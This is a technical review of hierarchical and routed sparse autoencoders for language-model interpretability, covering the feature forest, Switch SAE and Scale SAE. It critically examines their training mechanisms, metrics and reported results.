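The feature forest consists of four SAEs trained together on the same activations, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Each one reconstructs the whole input by itself, with about 50 active latents. During training, a feedback rule adjusts each SAE's sparsity penalty to reach that number. A token therefore activates about 200 latents across the forest, but a reader can use just one of the SAEs.

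Every 5,000 training steps, the method gives each latent as its parent the latent in the next coarser SAE whose encoder direction has the highest cosine similarity to its own. Luo and colleagues got almost the same results using decoder directions or how often the latents fire together. Unlike in Tree SAE, live latents can change parents. The main experiments use 100 million activations from layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B in batches of 1,024, so a single pass over the data allows about 19 revisions of the tree.

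At each level, the 20% of latents with the weakest matches get no parent. Luo and colleagues call this a partial tree. Each of these latents is the root of its own tree, as is every latent in the coarsest SAE. By this rule, about 22,900 of the 30,720 latents have a parent, and latents in the first three SAEs have 1.6 children on average.

The quota is 20% however good or bad the matches are. AG-SAE has the same total number of latents but assigns parents to only 7,091 of them. Its test is much stricter and rejects some legitimate pairs, so neither number is the right one. Still, the 20% quota probably includes many weak links.

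In H-SAE, a child latent such as "corgi" adds to what its parent "dog" has already contributed. In the feature forest, the two latents belong to separate reconstructions, so the finer SAE's "corgi" latent has to include the dog direction unless another latent in the same SAE supplies it. Parents and children therefore tend to point in similar directions, which is why a search by similarity can work.

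But if the coarser SAE also has a "corgi" latent, the search will select it instead of "dog" because it is a closer match. The forest then links two copies of one concept, and "dog" can appear only at a still coarser level.

In *SAE++*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also build a hierarchy without a gate, by training a second SAE on the first one's decoder directions. "Truck" and "jeep" can then share a "vehicle" latent above them.

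### A penalty and a random swap

Two additions to training tie the levels together. The first is a penalty on any difference between a parent's output and the combined output of its children. Apart from scaling, it is

$$\rho \sum_{p} \Big\| z_p d_p - \sum_{c \in C(p)} z_c d_c \Big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $C(p)$ is the set of $p$'s children and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the earlier example, corgi tokens are at $(1,1,0)$ and greyhound tokens are at $(1,0,1)$. Suppose the coarse SAE has one "dog" latent for both breeds, while the finer SAE has a latent for each. With the best shared direction, $(2,1,1)/\sqrt{6}$, the "dog" latent outputs $(1, 0.5, 0.5)$ on a corgi token. The "corgi" latent outputs $(1,1,0)$, so the squared difference between the two outputs is 0.5.

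The squared difference rises to 2 if "dog" stays silent on the corgi token, and it is 1.5 if "dog" fires but "corgi" stays silent. The penalty is therefore lower when both fire, but it is only one term in the loss. If keeping "dog" silent lowers the other terms enough to offset the higher penalty, training can still produce a "dog" feature that doesn't fire on the corgi token.

The example also shows why a large $\rho$ is harmful. The remaining 0.5 can't disappear while one direction has to match two different breeds, so a stronger penalty pushes the breeds' directions towards each other. Luo and colleagues found that increasing $\rho$ improved agreement between levels but eventually reduced the variance explained.

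The second addition is a random swap. While reconstructing the input at the parent's level, training sometimes replaces the parent's contribution with its children's:

$$z_p d_p \;\longrightarrow\; \sum_{c \in C(p)} z_c d_c \quad \text{with probability } r = 5\%.$$

The children then receive a training signal from the coarser SAE's error and have to fit in with its other latents.

The paper's formula reverses the two probabilities. As printed, a rate of 5% would replace the parent with its children 95% of the time. But Luo and colleagues write that setting both $\rho$ and $r$ to zero would leave four independent SAEs, which is true only if $r$ is the probability of replacing the parent. They also warn that a high $r$ adds too much noise. The intended replacement rate is therefore 5%, and a reimplementation should switch the two probabilities in the printed formula.

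### How often a child fires alone

Luo and colleagues compare the forest with trees made by training four separate SAEs of the same sizes and then running the same search for parents. They compare activation coverage, averaged over all links.

They also test whether a parent's children summarise it. They predict that a parent is active whenever at least one of its children is, then count the parents for which this prediction is wrong. This count is called the Hamming distance, and lower is better. All the SAEs in the table have about 50 active latents.

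| Activations | Coverage, forest | Coverage, separate SAEs | Hamming distance, forest | Hamming distance, separate SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.752 | 0.651 | 23.2 | 34.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 0.769 | 0.662 | 21.3 | 36.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.800 | 0.729 | 19.4 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 0.347 | 0.309 | 28.7 | 46.4 |

Training the levels together helps in every row. On layer 13, it also raises the share of a parent's firings on which a given child fires, from 0.343 to 0.432. Training them together still helps with 80 or 100 active latents per level.

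But even in the forest, the average child at layer 13 fires without its parent 23% of the time. If each link held 77% of the time independently, a latent in the finest SAE would fire together with all three of its ancestors only about 45% of the time. Grandien and colleagues, who expect an active child to imply an active parent, accept a link in their own graphs only if its coverage, weighted toward strong child activations, is at least 0.9. The average link in the forest falls short of that.

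On Qwen3-4B, the average child fires without its parent about two-thirds of the time. Luo and colleagues count this model as evidence that the method works across architectures, and the forest beats the separate SAEs there. But knowing a feature's parent is of little use for predicting activations if the parent is usually inactive when the child fires. Both kinds of SAE explain 98.8% of the variance on this model, perhaps because a few very large directions dominate it, as they do in GPT-2. If so, the SAEs could score well without representing much of the text's content. Luo and colleagues don't explain the low coverage, though they say of mismatches in general that some may arise because certain activations aren't hierarchical.

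Neither measure tests meaning, so a forest of exact copies would get a perfect score on both. Conversely, "dog" firing on a poodle counts as an error if the tree has no poodle latent, even though nothing is wrong with the hierarchy. The training penalty also pushes directly towards good scores on both measures.

### What each part contributes

Luo and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on layer 13 and measured the Hamming distance again.

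| Version | Hamming distance |
|---|---|
| Full method | 21.3 |
| No random swap | 22.2 |
| No more than two children per parent | 22.8 |
| A parent for every latent | 24.0 |
| Parents fixed early in training | 24.2 |
| No penalty | 29.7 |
| Separately trained SAEs | 36.1 |

The penalty accounts for most of the reduction in distance. The swap alone reduces the distance from 36.1 to 29.7, but adding it to the penalty reduces the distance by only 0.9. Luo and colleagues call both mechanisms essential. The figures support that for the penalty, but the 0.9 from adding the swap could be ordinary variation between training runs.

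Fixing the parents early raises the distance by 2.9, which suggests that letting live latents change parents is worthwhile. The comparison with a full tree, where every latent has a parent, is harder to interpret because the full tree's score includes the worst-matched 20% of latents and the partial tree's score does not. The partial tree could therefore score better even if its other links were no better.

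Luo and colleagues also conclude that concepts in language models naturally split into more than two parts, based on their test of limiting each parent to two children. The difference of 1.5 is weak evidence for this, because any limit forces some latents away from their closest match, and the average parent has fewer than two children.

### Do the links make sense?

Some of the trees are easy to read. In one, a general latent for time has a child for daily timescales and another for longer periods. The daily branch contains latents for the word "day" and for parts of the day such as "morning". Another tree starts from language in general and has a branch for written material, which separates documents from paper. Luo and colleagues caution that such labels simplify what the latents respond to.

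For a broader test, Luo and colleagues sampled 5,000 links. For each link, they gave a language model, Qwen3-Max, 15 passages that activate each of the two latents and asked whether one latent's concept was a more specific version of the other's. The model accepted more links from the forest than from the trees built afterwards, but they show the rates only in a chart. They also didn't tell the model which latent was supposed to be the parent or ask it to decide, so a link from "corgi" down to "dog" would pass.

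As further evidence, they show that activations that trigger children of the same parent lie close together on a two-dimensional map. This evidence is weak, because the method gives latents the same parent when their encoder directions resemble that parent's, and latents with similar encoder directions respond to similar activations. The finding that siblings don't fire together more often than in the separate SAEs is more informative, because it suggests that the penalty hasn't turned them into duplicates of one another.

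Shen and colleagues, who built AG-SAE, later trained their own feature forest on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. Their language-model judge accepted 57% of the forest's links as meaningful, compared with 69% of the single-parent links that AG-SAE's search found in an ordinary flat SAE after training. This seems to contradict Luo and colleagues' result, but their baseline linked separately trained SAEs by similarity alone, while Shen and colleagues used a search that rejects most possible links.

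Being selective makes a high acceptance rate easier to reach. On AG-SAE's starting dictionary, the search gave parents to only 3,125 latents. If Shen and colleagues kept the forest's 20% quota, a rate of 57% would mean about 13,000 meaningful links and nearly 10,000 that are not meaningful. The forest therefore gives readers more to explore, but a link chosen at random has a fairly high chance of misleading them.

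The forest did much better on Shen and colleagues' statistical tests, which shows that a link can be reliable without making sense to a reader. In 93% of its links, the relation between parent and child held up on new data, compared with 72% for the single-parent links in the flat SAE. In 92% of links, the child improved the reconstruction beyond what its parent could do, so most children are not just copies of their parents.

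On Shen and colleagues' artificial data, the forest learned 23 of the 24 concepts but recovered only two of the eight single-parent links, no more than Tree SAE did. Missing concepts could explain Tree SAE's result but not the forest's. The forest may have linked copies of the same concept instead, since a small set of concepts could fit into several of its levels.

### Effects on the latents themselves

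Luo and colleagues ran SAEBench on each level as if it were an ordinary SAE. The table shows two of the four sizes. Higher is better for every metric, so the absorption figures are one minus the usual rate.

| Measure | Forest, 4,096 latents | Separate SAE, 4,096 | Forest, 16,384 latents | Separate SAE, 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.651 | 0.651 | 0.710 | 0.712 |
| Absorption | 0.981 | 0.974 | 0.922 | 0.844 |
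| Automated interpretability | 0.814 | 0.829 | 0.869 | 0.861 |
| RAVEL | 0.582 | 0.609 | 0.654 | 0.661 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.286 | 0.302 | 0.324 | 0.338 |
| Sparse probing | 0.873 | 0.879 | 0.873 | 0.855 |

RAVEL tests whether changing a few latents can alter one fact about something, such as the country a city is in, without altering others. Spurious correlation removal tests whether switching latents off can stop a classifier from using a misleading cue. Sparse probing measures how well a classifier does with only five latents.

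The separate SAEs do better on RAVEL at three of the four sizes and tie at the fourth. They also do better on spurious correlation removal at every size except the smallest. The gaps are small, but they suggest that tying the levels together may make latents slightly less useful for targeted changes. The interpretability scores differ by at most 0.015, which is too little to be meaningful by the standard of Chanin's audit.

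The forest's only clear gain is in absorption, and it grows with dictionary size. At 2,048 latents, the separate SAE is slightly better, with 0.988 against 0.983. At 16,384, the forest halves the absorption rate, from 15.6% to 7.8%, and explains almost as much variance. Shen and colleagues measured a similar rate of 10.2% in their forest, slightly below the 12.7% of their nested-prefix SAE. But their flat SAE had a rate of 51.4%, more than three times that of Luo and colleagues' separate SAE, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on the baseline.

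It isn't obvious why a forest without a gate should reduce absorption. Suppose the coarse "dog" latent has two children, one for corgis and one for every dog except corgis. Together they match their parent on every token, so the penalty is satisfied even though the second is a clear case of absorption. Luo and colleagues didn't design the method to prevent absorption, and they point only to a general similarity with nested-prefix training.

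One possible explanation is that the penalty carries general latents from the coarse SAEs into the finer ones. An SAE with only 2,048 latents has little room for specific concepts and shows almost no absorption. If its latent for words starting with S has a single child, the penalty pulls that child towards the same behaviour, and the same can happen at the next two levels. Measuring absorption separately for latents with and without a parent would test this, because the 20% without a parent have no coarser latent to be pulled towards.

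## What happens when a router sends each activation to one small dictionary?

The feature forest trains four complete dictionaries on every activation. The Switch SAE, described in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, has many small dictionaries, called experts, and runs only one of them on each activation. Mudide, Engels and colleagues wanted an SAE that needed less compute, rather than a hierarchy. They expected that finding all the features of a very large language model would take billions of latents.

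In a wide TopK SAE, most of the computation goes into the encoder, which scores every latent to find the few that stay active. With 24,576 latents and 32 active, the encoder computes 24,576 dot products, while the decoder adds only 32 directions. If 16 experts divide those latents equally and the router sends each activation to one expert, that expert's encoder computes 1,536 dot products and the router computes 16.

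### How the router chooses an expert

The router is a single matrix with one row per expert. It gives each expert a probability, and the most probable expert, $i^*$, reconstructs the activation:

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_{\text{router}}(x - b_{\text{router}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = p_{i^*}(x)\,E_{i^*}(x - b) + b .$$

Here $b_{\text{router}}$ and $b$ are learned offsets, and each expert $E_i$ is a small TopK SAE with its own encoder and decoder. The softmax takes the exponential of each expert's score and divides it by the sum of these exponentials. If three experts score 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The first expert runs, and the network can skip the other two.

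Choosing the expert with the highest score gives the router no gradient to learn from, because the same expert still runs if its score rises from 2 to 2.01. Multiplying the expert's output by its probability provides a gradient. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) used the same method to route tokens inside a language model, and the Switch SAE is named after that design.

To see how the router learns, leave out the offsets and let $e$ be the chosen expert's output and $p$ its probability. The derivative of the squared error $\|x - p\,e\|^2$ with respect to $p$ is

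$$-2\,e \cdot (x - p\,e).$$

If the expert reproduces the input exactly, so that $e = x$, the derivative is $-2(1-p)\|x\|^2$, which is negative, so training raises $p$. If the expert's output is perpendicular to the input, the derivative is $2p\|e\|^2$, so training lowers $p$, and the router may eventually choose another expert.

The router therefore gets feedback on the chosen expert, but not on how well another would have done on the same input. Fedus and colleagues found that one expert per input was enough to train the router in their language models, although earlier researchers had thought a router needed to compare at least two to learn anything.

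Multiplying the expert's output by the router's probability shrinks the reconstruction. At a probability of 0.67, an expert that reproduces the input exactly still leaves an error of about 11% of the input's squared length. The expert can compensate with larger outputs, but the right amount differs between inputs, so the loss favours a confident router. A latent's value also no longer measures how much the latent adds to the reconstruction, because that depends on the router's probability too.

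### Keeping every expert in use

If an expert happens to do slightly better early in training, the router picks it more often, so it gets more training and improves further. Mixture-of-experts language models, which also use routed experts, have the same problem. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) point out in *RouterInterp* that without a countermeasure, these models tend to use only a few experts and leave the rest undertrained.

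Mudide and colleagues therefore add a load-balancing term to the reconstruction loss, again taken from *Switch Transformers*:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\, N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i .$$

$N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of a batch's activations that go to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives that expert, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the term.

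With two experts, suppose that the first one's share and average probability are both $q$. The sum, multiplied by $N = 2$, is then

$$2\big(q^2 + (1-q)^2\big) = 1 + (2q - 1)^2 .$$

This is lowest, at 1, when each expert gets half the activations. It is 1.64 when the first expert gets 90% of them and 2 when that expert gets all of them.

The shares $f_i$ are counts and can't be differentiated, so the gradient flows only through the probabilities $P_i$. If the first of two experts gets 90% of the activations, the term equals $2(0.9P_1 + 0.1P_2)$. Moving probability from the first expert to the second reduces it, and some activations will then switch experts. Once the shares are equal, the term is 1 whatever the probabilities are, so it no longer shifts probability between the experts.

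Using the experts evenly doesn't always minimize the term, because an expert's share of the activations can differ from its average probability. Suppose the first expert narrowly wins 60% of the activations, with a probability of 0.51 on each, and has a probability of zero on the rest. Its average probability is only 0.31, and the term falls to 0.92. But training is unlikely to stay there, because the gradient still moves probability away from the busier expert, and a small shift is enough to reverse its narrow wins.

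Mudide and colleagues added this term to reduce computing overhead, since experts on separate processors run most efficiently when their loads are equal. They found that it also improved reconstruction.

### Results at equal compute and at equal width

Mudide and colleagues ran their main experiments on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They trained each SAE for 100,000 steps on about 820 million tokens of web text. They compared a baseline TopK SAE with 24,576 latents to two kinds of Switch SAE.

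| Comparison | Experts | Latents per expert | Latents in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP-matched | 2, 4 or 8 | 24,576 | 49,152 to 196,608 |
| Width-matched | 16, 32, 64 or 128 | 1,536 down to 192 | 24,576 |

In the FLOP-matched comparison, the Switch SAEs had lower reconstruction error than the TopK SAE and recovered more of the language model's loss. They kept improving as the number of experts rose from two to eight. They also reached the TopK SAE's final error in under 20,000 steps, a fifth of its training. In scaling tests, Switch SAEs often reached the same error as TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the compute.

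These savings are in arithmetic, and training time may not fall by as much. A reader of the original post noticed that the published training code computed every expert's latents and then discarded those the router had not selected. The learned features should be the same either way, but an implementation has to skip the unused experts to save any computation. The first author replied that wider TopK SAEs did take substantially longer to train, which suggests that the encoder is a bottleneck. The author was also working on code to divide the experts among processors.

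In the width-matched comparison, the Switch SAEs consistently did worse than the TopK SAE on both measures, because they could use only one expert's latents for each activation. The 16-expert version did roughly a sixteenth of the arithmetic, and it still beat the Gated SAE, an older design that decides separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. With 64 experts, the Switch SAE still beat the ReLU SAE on both measures. Mudide and colleagues conclude that routing can reduce arithmetic by up to 128 times while matching the performance of a ReLU SAE. The 128-expert version did not match the TopK SAE, which is a much harder target.

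Switch SAEs worked well throughout the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its results, but less well on the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, the two kinds of component that make up a layer. Mudide and colleagues used the residual stream for their main experiments. They also trained on the separate attention and MLP outputs at four layers of GPT-2, and on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. They call the loss of quality at equal size, especially on attention and MLP outputs, the design's most significant limitation.

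### Why experts learn the same features

Suppose an SAE needs latents for "dog", "wine" and "past tense", and that past-tense verbs occur in texts about both dogs and wine. A flat dictionary needs three latents. If one expert handles dogs and another handles wine, each needs its own "past tense" latent, for a total of four. Dividing the activations by tense would be worse, because both experts would then need "dog" and "wine" latents. If a token involves both dogs and wine, the selected expert can represent only one of the two concepts unless it has learned both.

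Readers of the original post predicted this duplication of features and suggested keeping one expert always on for the common ones, which later designs did. H-SAE has a milder version of the problem because its child dictionaries have to learn "French" separately under "wine" and "cheese". But several H-SAE parents can be active at once, so a top-level "French" latent can represent the feature for all of them, whereas a Switch SAE has no latents outside its experts.

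Mudide and colleagues measured the duplication by finding each latent's nearest neighbour, the latent whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity to its own. In the width-matched Switch SAEs, 5% to 10% of latents had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.9, compared with practically none in the TopK SAE. Duplicates were more common with more experts and less common at higher L0.

They estimate that strict duplicates reduce the dictionary's capacity by up to 10%. The actual loss depends on how many copies each duplicated feature has. If 10% of latents were duplicates and all came in pairs, they would waste 5% of the dictionary, since one latent in each pair is still useful. If each duplicated feature had 16 copies, they would waste 9.4%.

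A loss of that size seems too small to explain why Switch SAEs do worse at equal width, because a TopK SAE with 10% fewer latents should be only slightly worse. The effect of L0 also points to another cause, since duplicates are most common at low L0, where width-matched Switch SAEs perform particularly well. Mudide and colleagues suggest that the few features that matter most for an activation may belong to the same expert. If so, the main problem at higher L0 could be that the chosen expert lacks useful features, which is more likely when it has to supply 64 of them than when it has to supply 8.

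Latents can also be redundant without being near-copies. The average similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour changed with L0 and the number of experts in much the same way as the duplicate rate. Mudide and colleagues also compared whole experts in a 16-expert SAE with an L0 of 64. For each pair of experts, they matched every latent in one with its nearest neighbour in the other and averaged the similarities. Every pair scored higher than random blocks of the same size from a TopK SAE, which scored about 0.2, as experts with completely separate features should. Some experts had little in common with most others, but certain pairs were highly similar, so the experts had specialised only moderately.

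Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) contradict the original result in *Beyond Redundancy*, using a later FLOP-matched test. They also used layer 8 of GPT-2, but with much smaller dictionaries. Their Switch SAE had 32 experts of 768 latents each but did not beat a TopK SAE with 768 latents in total, which they attribute to duplicate features.

The difference in size makes that plausible. If every expert needs its own copy of the same 400 common latents, those copies fill more than half of a 768-latent expert but less than 2% of one with 24,576. But duplicates can't be the whole explanation. Xu and colleagues found that the Switch SAE recovered less of the language model's loss than the TopK SAE, especially at an L0 of 32 or more. If all 32 experts were identical copies of the TopK SAE, they would match its performance, apart from the shrinkage caused by the router's probability. Undertraining may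 be part of the reason, since each expert trains on about a thirty-second of the activations.

### A mixed interpretability result

Mudide and colleagues applied automated interpretability scoring to 1,000 random latents from each SAE. In the FLOP-matched comparison, Switch latents scored about as interpretable as TopK latents, even though the Switch SAEs had up to eight times as many.

In the width-matched comparison, the judge used only a latent's description to predict whether the latent fired on a passage. It was more accurate for Switch latents than for TopK latents on passages where the latent fired, but less accurate on passages where it didn't. Mudide and colleagues think Switch SAEs have more duplicates of frequent features. These features may be easy to recognise, but a broad description such as "common function words" also leads the judge to predict activations that don't occur.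 A test that used only passages where the latent fires would have made the Switch SAEs look more interpretable than the TopK SAE.

They did not test whether latents are useful for steering a language model or tracing its computations, but they warn that duplicate latents could complicate both. To suppress a concept, for example, a researcher would have to find its copy in every expert, because each copy acts only on the activations sent to its expert.

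### Is an expert a concept?

A Switch SAE has no latents above its experts, so an expert could represent a general concept only through the latents inside it. Muchane and colleagues point out that Switch experts do not separate high-level features from low-level ones, and that an expert's latents were not designed to be interpreted as a group.

The geometry of the latents supports this. Mudide and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps of the encoder and decoder directions in a Switch SAE with about 65,000 latents and eight experts. The encoder directions clustered by expert, but the decoder directions did not cluster as clearly. Many isolated points around the edges of the encoder map turned out to be tight groups of duplicates from different experts.

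The difference may arise because each training step moves a latent's encoder direction along the inputs its expert receives, but moves its decoder direction along the remaining error. The encoder directions pick up whatever those inputs have in common, while the error contains less of this common part once the expert has learned to reconstruct it. The clusters therefore suggest that each expert receives similar activations. They don't show that its latents represent related concepts, since the decoder directions, not the encoder directions, represent concepts in the reconstruction.

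Load balancing also makes it unlikely that an expert will match a concept, because the loss pushes every expert towards the same share of activations, while concepts vary widely in frequency. With eight experts, each share is about an eighth of all activations, and even with 128 experts it is 0.8%. "Dog" is far too rare to fill an expert, so it has to share one with other topics, while something as common as punctuation may have to be divided among several.

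Xu and colleagues ran a small test of specialisation with 1,500 past-tense verbs. When their SAE used one expert per activation, it spread the verbs fairly evenly across the experts. This is evidence against a "past tense" expert, but only weak evidence against specialisation in general, because a router that divided activations by topic would also scatter the verbs.

Language models with built-in experts provide a more direct test, although their experts transform activations instead of reconstructing them, and several run for each token. Lasy and colleagues used SAE latents to predict which experts a token would activate. For each expert, they took the 20 most predictive latents, had a language model describe them and sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. If each expert handled one subject, its 20 latents should fall into a single group. On average, they fell into 11.3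 groups in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 10.8 in OLMoE, a smaller model. Twenty random latents would cover about 16.6 groups, so each expert specializes to some extent but still handles many unrelated subjects.

Lasy and colleagues suggest that mixing unrelated subjects in one expert may even help, because they rarely occur together and so interfere little. They also argue that when a batch contains only a few texts, load balancing forces the router to spread the same subject over many experts. The first argument could apply to a Switch SAE, whose latents also interfere less if they rarely fire together. Whether the second applies depends on how many different texts go into each batch.

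Routing can also produce gaps that resemble feature absorption. Suppose one expert has a "dog" latent, but the router sends most corgi tokens to another expert. The "dog" latent then does not fire on those tokens, even if no "corgi" latent has absorbed its direction. If the second expert learns its own "dog" latent, neither latent covers all dogs. Ordinary absorption can still occur within an expert, because each expert is a plain TopK SAE. Mudide and colleagues suggest that a hierarchy of routers might reveal more about feature splitting, but it would divide the activations more finely without adding a general "dog" latent at any level.

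### Reusing a language model's own router

An expert can be useful to a dictionary without representing a concept. In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) use the router already inside a mixture-of-experts language model instead of training one. They work with one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, where the model selects eight of 128 experts for each token. Each expert gets its own dictionary of 512 latents, which is used only when the language model runs that expert and keeps at most four latents active. The dictionaries reconstruct the experts' outputs rather than the residual stream.

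This SAE explained 51.8% of the variance in those outputs. Bistras and Johnson compared it with an SAE that also had 65,536 latents in total but assigned its dictionaries by rank, with one for the router's first choice, one for its second and so on. That SAE explained 48.1%, even though it had 16 times as many latents available per token. When they kept the original design but shuffled the link between experts and dictionaries for every text, the variance explained fell to 38.7%, so a consistent link between an expert and its dictionary helps reconstruction.

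Some of this advantage comes from a limit on each expert's output rather than from concepts. Each expert in this model can write to at most 704 of the layer's 2,816 dimensions, so knowing which expert produced an output already narrows down what it can be. Bistras and Johnson did not measure how much of the gain comes from this limit. They trained on only 10 million tokens, so the other versions might catch up with more training.

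Bistras and Johnson's timings also support the concern about counting arithmetic alone. The expert-linked SAE took 10% to 12% longer to train than the rank-based one, even though it scored a sixteenth as many latents. They did not compare it with an SAE that has a learned router, such as the Switch SAE, or check whether different experts' dictionaries had learned the same features.

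## Can routed dictionaries be kept from learning the same features?

A Switch SAE sends each activation to one expert, so every expert needs its own copy of any feature that occurs in all kinds of text. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* suggested sending each activation to several experts instead. Xu and colleagues did this in Scale SAE and also changed the encoder to make the latents within each expert more distinct.

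### Opening several experts at once

Scale SAE's router gives every expert a probability, as in the Switch SAE, but the $e$ most probable experts all run. Each open expert $i$ scores its latents by computing $W_i^{\text{enc}} x$. A single TopK then keeps the $k$ highest scores from all the open experts together, so one expert may supply most of the active latents and another none. The reconstruction is

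$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i \in T(x)} p_i(x)\, W_i^{\text{dec}} z_i ,$$

where $T(x)$ is the set of open experts, $p_i(x)$ is the router's probability for expert $i$, and $z_i$ holds the values of that expert's active latents. The training loss is the same as the Switch SAE's, including the load-balancing term.

Suppose again that an SAE needs latents for "dog", "wine" and "past tense". If the router opens only one expert at a time, the dog expert and the wine expert each need a "past tense" latent. If it opens two, it can combine either of them with a grammar expert, so one "past tense" latent is enough. The shared TopK also discourages copies, because if two open experts both have a "past tense" latent, both can fire on the same token and take up two of the $k$ places. But it doesn't discourage copies in experts that rarely open together.

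Load balancing limits such sharing. In Xu and colleagues' main experiments, one in 32 experts is open on each token, so with equal load each would open on about 3% of tokens. A grammar expert useful on most tokens would have to open far more often, and the load-balancing term would penalize that.

Another difficulty is that TopK compares the latents' scores before the router's probabilities multiply them. Suppose one latent has a score of 3 in an expert with probability 0.1, and another has a score of 2 in an expert with probability 0.6. If their decoder directions have length one, they would contribute 0.3 and 1.2 to the reconstruction, but TopK ranks the first latent higher. The average probability of the open experts also shrinks as more of them open, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. With eight open experts, the average is at most 0.125.

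### Exaggerating the differences within an expert

The change to the encoder, which Xu and colleagues call Feature Scaling, splits each expert's encoder into an average and the deviations from it. If $\bar{W}_i$ is a matrix whose rows all equal the expert's average encoder direction, the scaled encoder is

$$\widehat{W}_i^{\text{enc}} = \bar{W}_i + (1 + \omega)\big(W_i^{\text{enc}} - \bar{W}_i\big),$$

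where training learns the number $\omega$. Xu and colleagues borrowed the idea from image processing, where a high-pass filter strengthens fine detail relative to the smooth background.

Suppose an expert has two latents with encoder directions $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$. Their average is $(3,0)$, and their cosine similarity is 0.8. Setting $\omega = 1$ doubles each direction's difference from the average. The directions become $(3,2)$ and $(3,-2)$, their similarity falls to 0.38, and each latent responds more to the component that distinguishes it from the other.

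However, an ordinary encoder could learn $(3,2)$ and $(3,-2)$ directly. For any fixed $\omega$ above $-1$, every scaled encoder corresponds to an unscaled one and vice versa, so Feature Scaling doesn't let the SAE represent anything new. Any benefit must come from how it changes training, for instance by updating the deviations faster than the average.

Xu and colleagues found that $\omega$ always became positive and was larger when more experts were open. They take this as a sign that the SAE benefits from amplifying fine detail. But $\omega$ could also be compensating for the router's small weights, which shrink the latent values most when many experts are open. The average of many random directions is close to zero, so early in training, increasing $\omega$ makes nearly the whole encoder larger. The resulting larger latent values would offset the shrinkage.

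Their other experiments don't rule this out. Replacing the average with a learned matrix worked about as well, which suggests the average isn't essential, but replacing it with the identity matrix worked much worse. They didn't try multiplying the entire encoder by one learned number, which would be a more direct test.

### What the ablations found

With one open expert, reconstruction error was high and training was unstable. Opening a second brought a large improvement, and opening more added little. With 16 open experts, performance dropped sharply when only a few latents could be active.

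This ablation doesn't isolate the effect of letting experts work together, because opening more experts may also have increased the number of available latents. In a related analysis, Xu and colleagues used 64 experts throughout and varied only how many were open. If the ablation did the same with their usual total of 24,576 latents, 384 were available with one open expert, 768 with two and 6,144 with sixteen. Comparing two open experts with one of twice the size would keep the number of available latents equal.

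The number of available latents can't be the whole explanation either, because results barely improved beyond two experts. The router may learn better when two experts run on the same input. The reconstruction error then gives it separate feedback on each, so it can shift weight to the more useful one.

Feature Scaling reduced error and raised loss recovered in nearly every setting. It helped most with 16 open experts and few active latents, the setting that had gone wrong, where it cut error by 10.9% on average. The router's weights are also smallest there, and the fewest latents are available to compensate for them, which fits the explanation that Feature Scaling mainly makes the encoder's outputs larger.

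### How much duplication disappears?

In their abstract, Xu and colleagues report 99% less feature redundancy than in existing routed SAEs. They measure redundancy as the share of latents whose nearest neighbour has a cosine similarity above 0.9. Every version with two or more open experts had far less redundancy than the version with one. At an L0 of 16, Feature Scaling alone reduced redundancy by more than half.

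They don't specify whether they compare encoder or decoder directions. The choice matters because Feature Scaling pushes the encoder directions apart by construction, as in the example above, but two latents could still add the same direction to the reconstruction. Mudide and colleagues avoided this problem in the Switch SAE by comparing decoder directions. A fixed threshold also hides how small a change is, since a pair whose similarity falls from 0.91 to 0.89 no longer counts as redundant.

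In the versions with several open experts, latents resembled others in the same expert but not those in different experts. With only one open expert, similarity was high both within and between experts. We would expect this if opening several experts removes the need for copies of features across experts and lets each expert specialise.

Xu and colleagues found that a small group of experts handled most past-tense verbs in their test when several experts were active per token. They don't show the same results for other words, so some of these experts might be active often on any text.

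A second measure of diversity, the share of active latents that two verb tokens have in common, is hard to interpret. Feature Scaling lowered this share by 6.19% on average when several experts were open, which the paper counts as an improvement. But the share was already low with one open expert, and the paper attributes that to redundancy, since similar tokens can activate different copies of one feature. A low share therefore doesn't by itself show that redundancy fell.

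Some duplication remains in one worked example. For the word "apples" in a sentence about liking apples and hating oranges, the router activated eight experts. Four of the eight most active latents came from a single expert and represented plural nouns, countable nouns, plants and fruits. Another expert contributed two duplicate latents for Apple, the company, although the sentence was about the fruit. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this duplication and the mixture of grammar and meaning in the first expert.

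### A baseline with 768 latents

On web text, Scale SAE's reconstruction error was 37% to 43% lower than the next-best design's at L0 values of 32, 64 and 128. The abstract reports a 24% reduction relative to earlier routed SAEs. Xu and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the 24%, which may be an average that includes lower L0 values, where the advantage was smaller.

Removing duplicates probably accounts for only a little of this improvement. Mudide and colleagues estimated that strict duplicates waste at most about 10% of a Switch SAE's dictionary, and recovering a tenth of the latents wouldn't normally cut the error by a third. Combining latents from several experts is a more likely cause.

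The choice of baseline also makes the margin look large. All the designs were meant to use equal compute, so Xu and colleagues gave the TopK SAE only as many latents as Scale SAE scores on one token:

| Design | Experts | Open per token | Latents per expert | Latents scored | Latents in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale SAE | 64 | 2 | 384 | 768 | 24,576 |
| Scale SAE | 128 | 4 | 192 | 768 | 24,576 |
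| Scale SAE | 256 | 8 | 96 | 768 | 24,576 |
| Switch SAE | 32 | 1 | 768 | 768 | 24,576 |
| TopK SAE | – | – | – | 768 | 768 |

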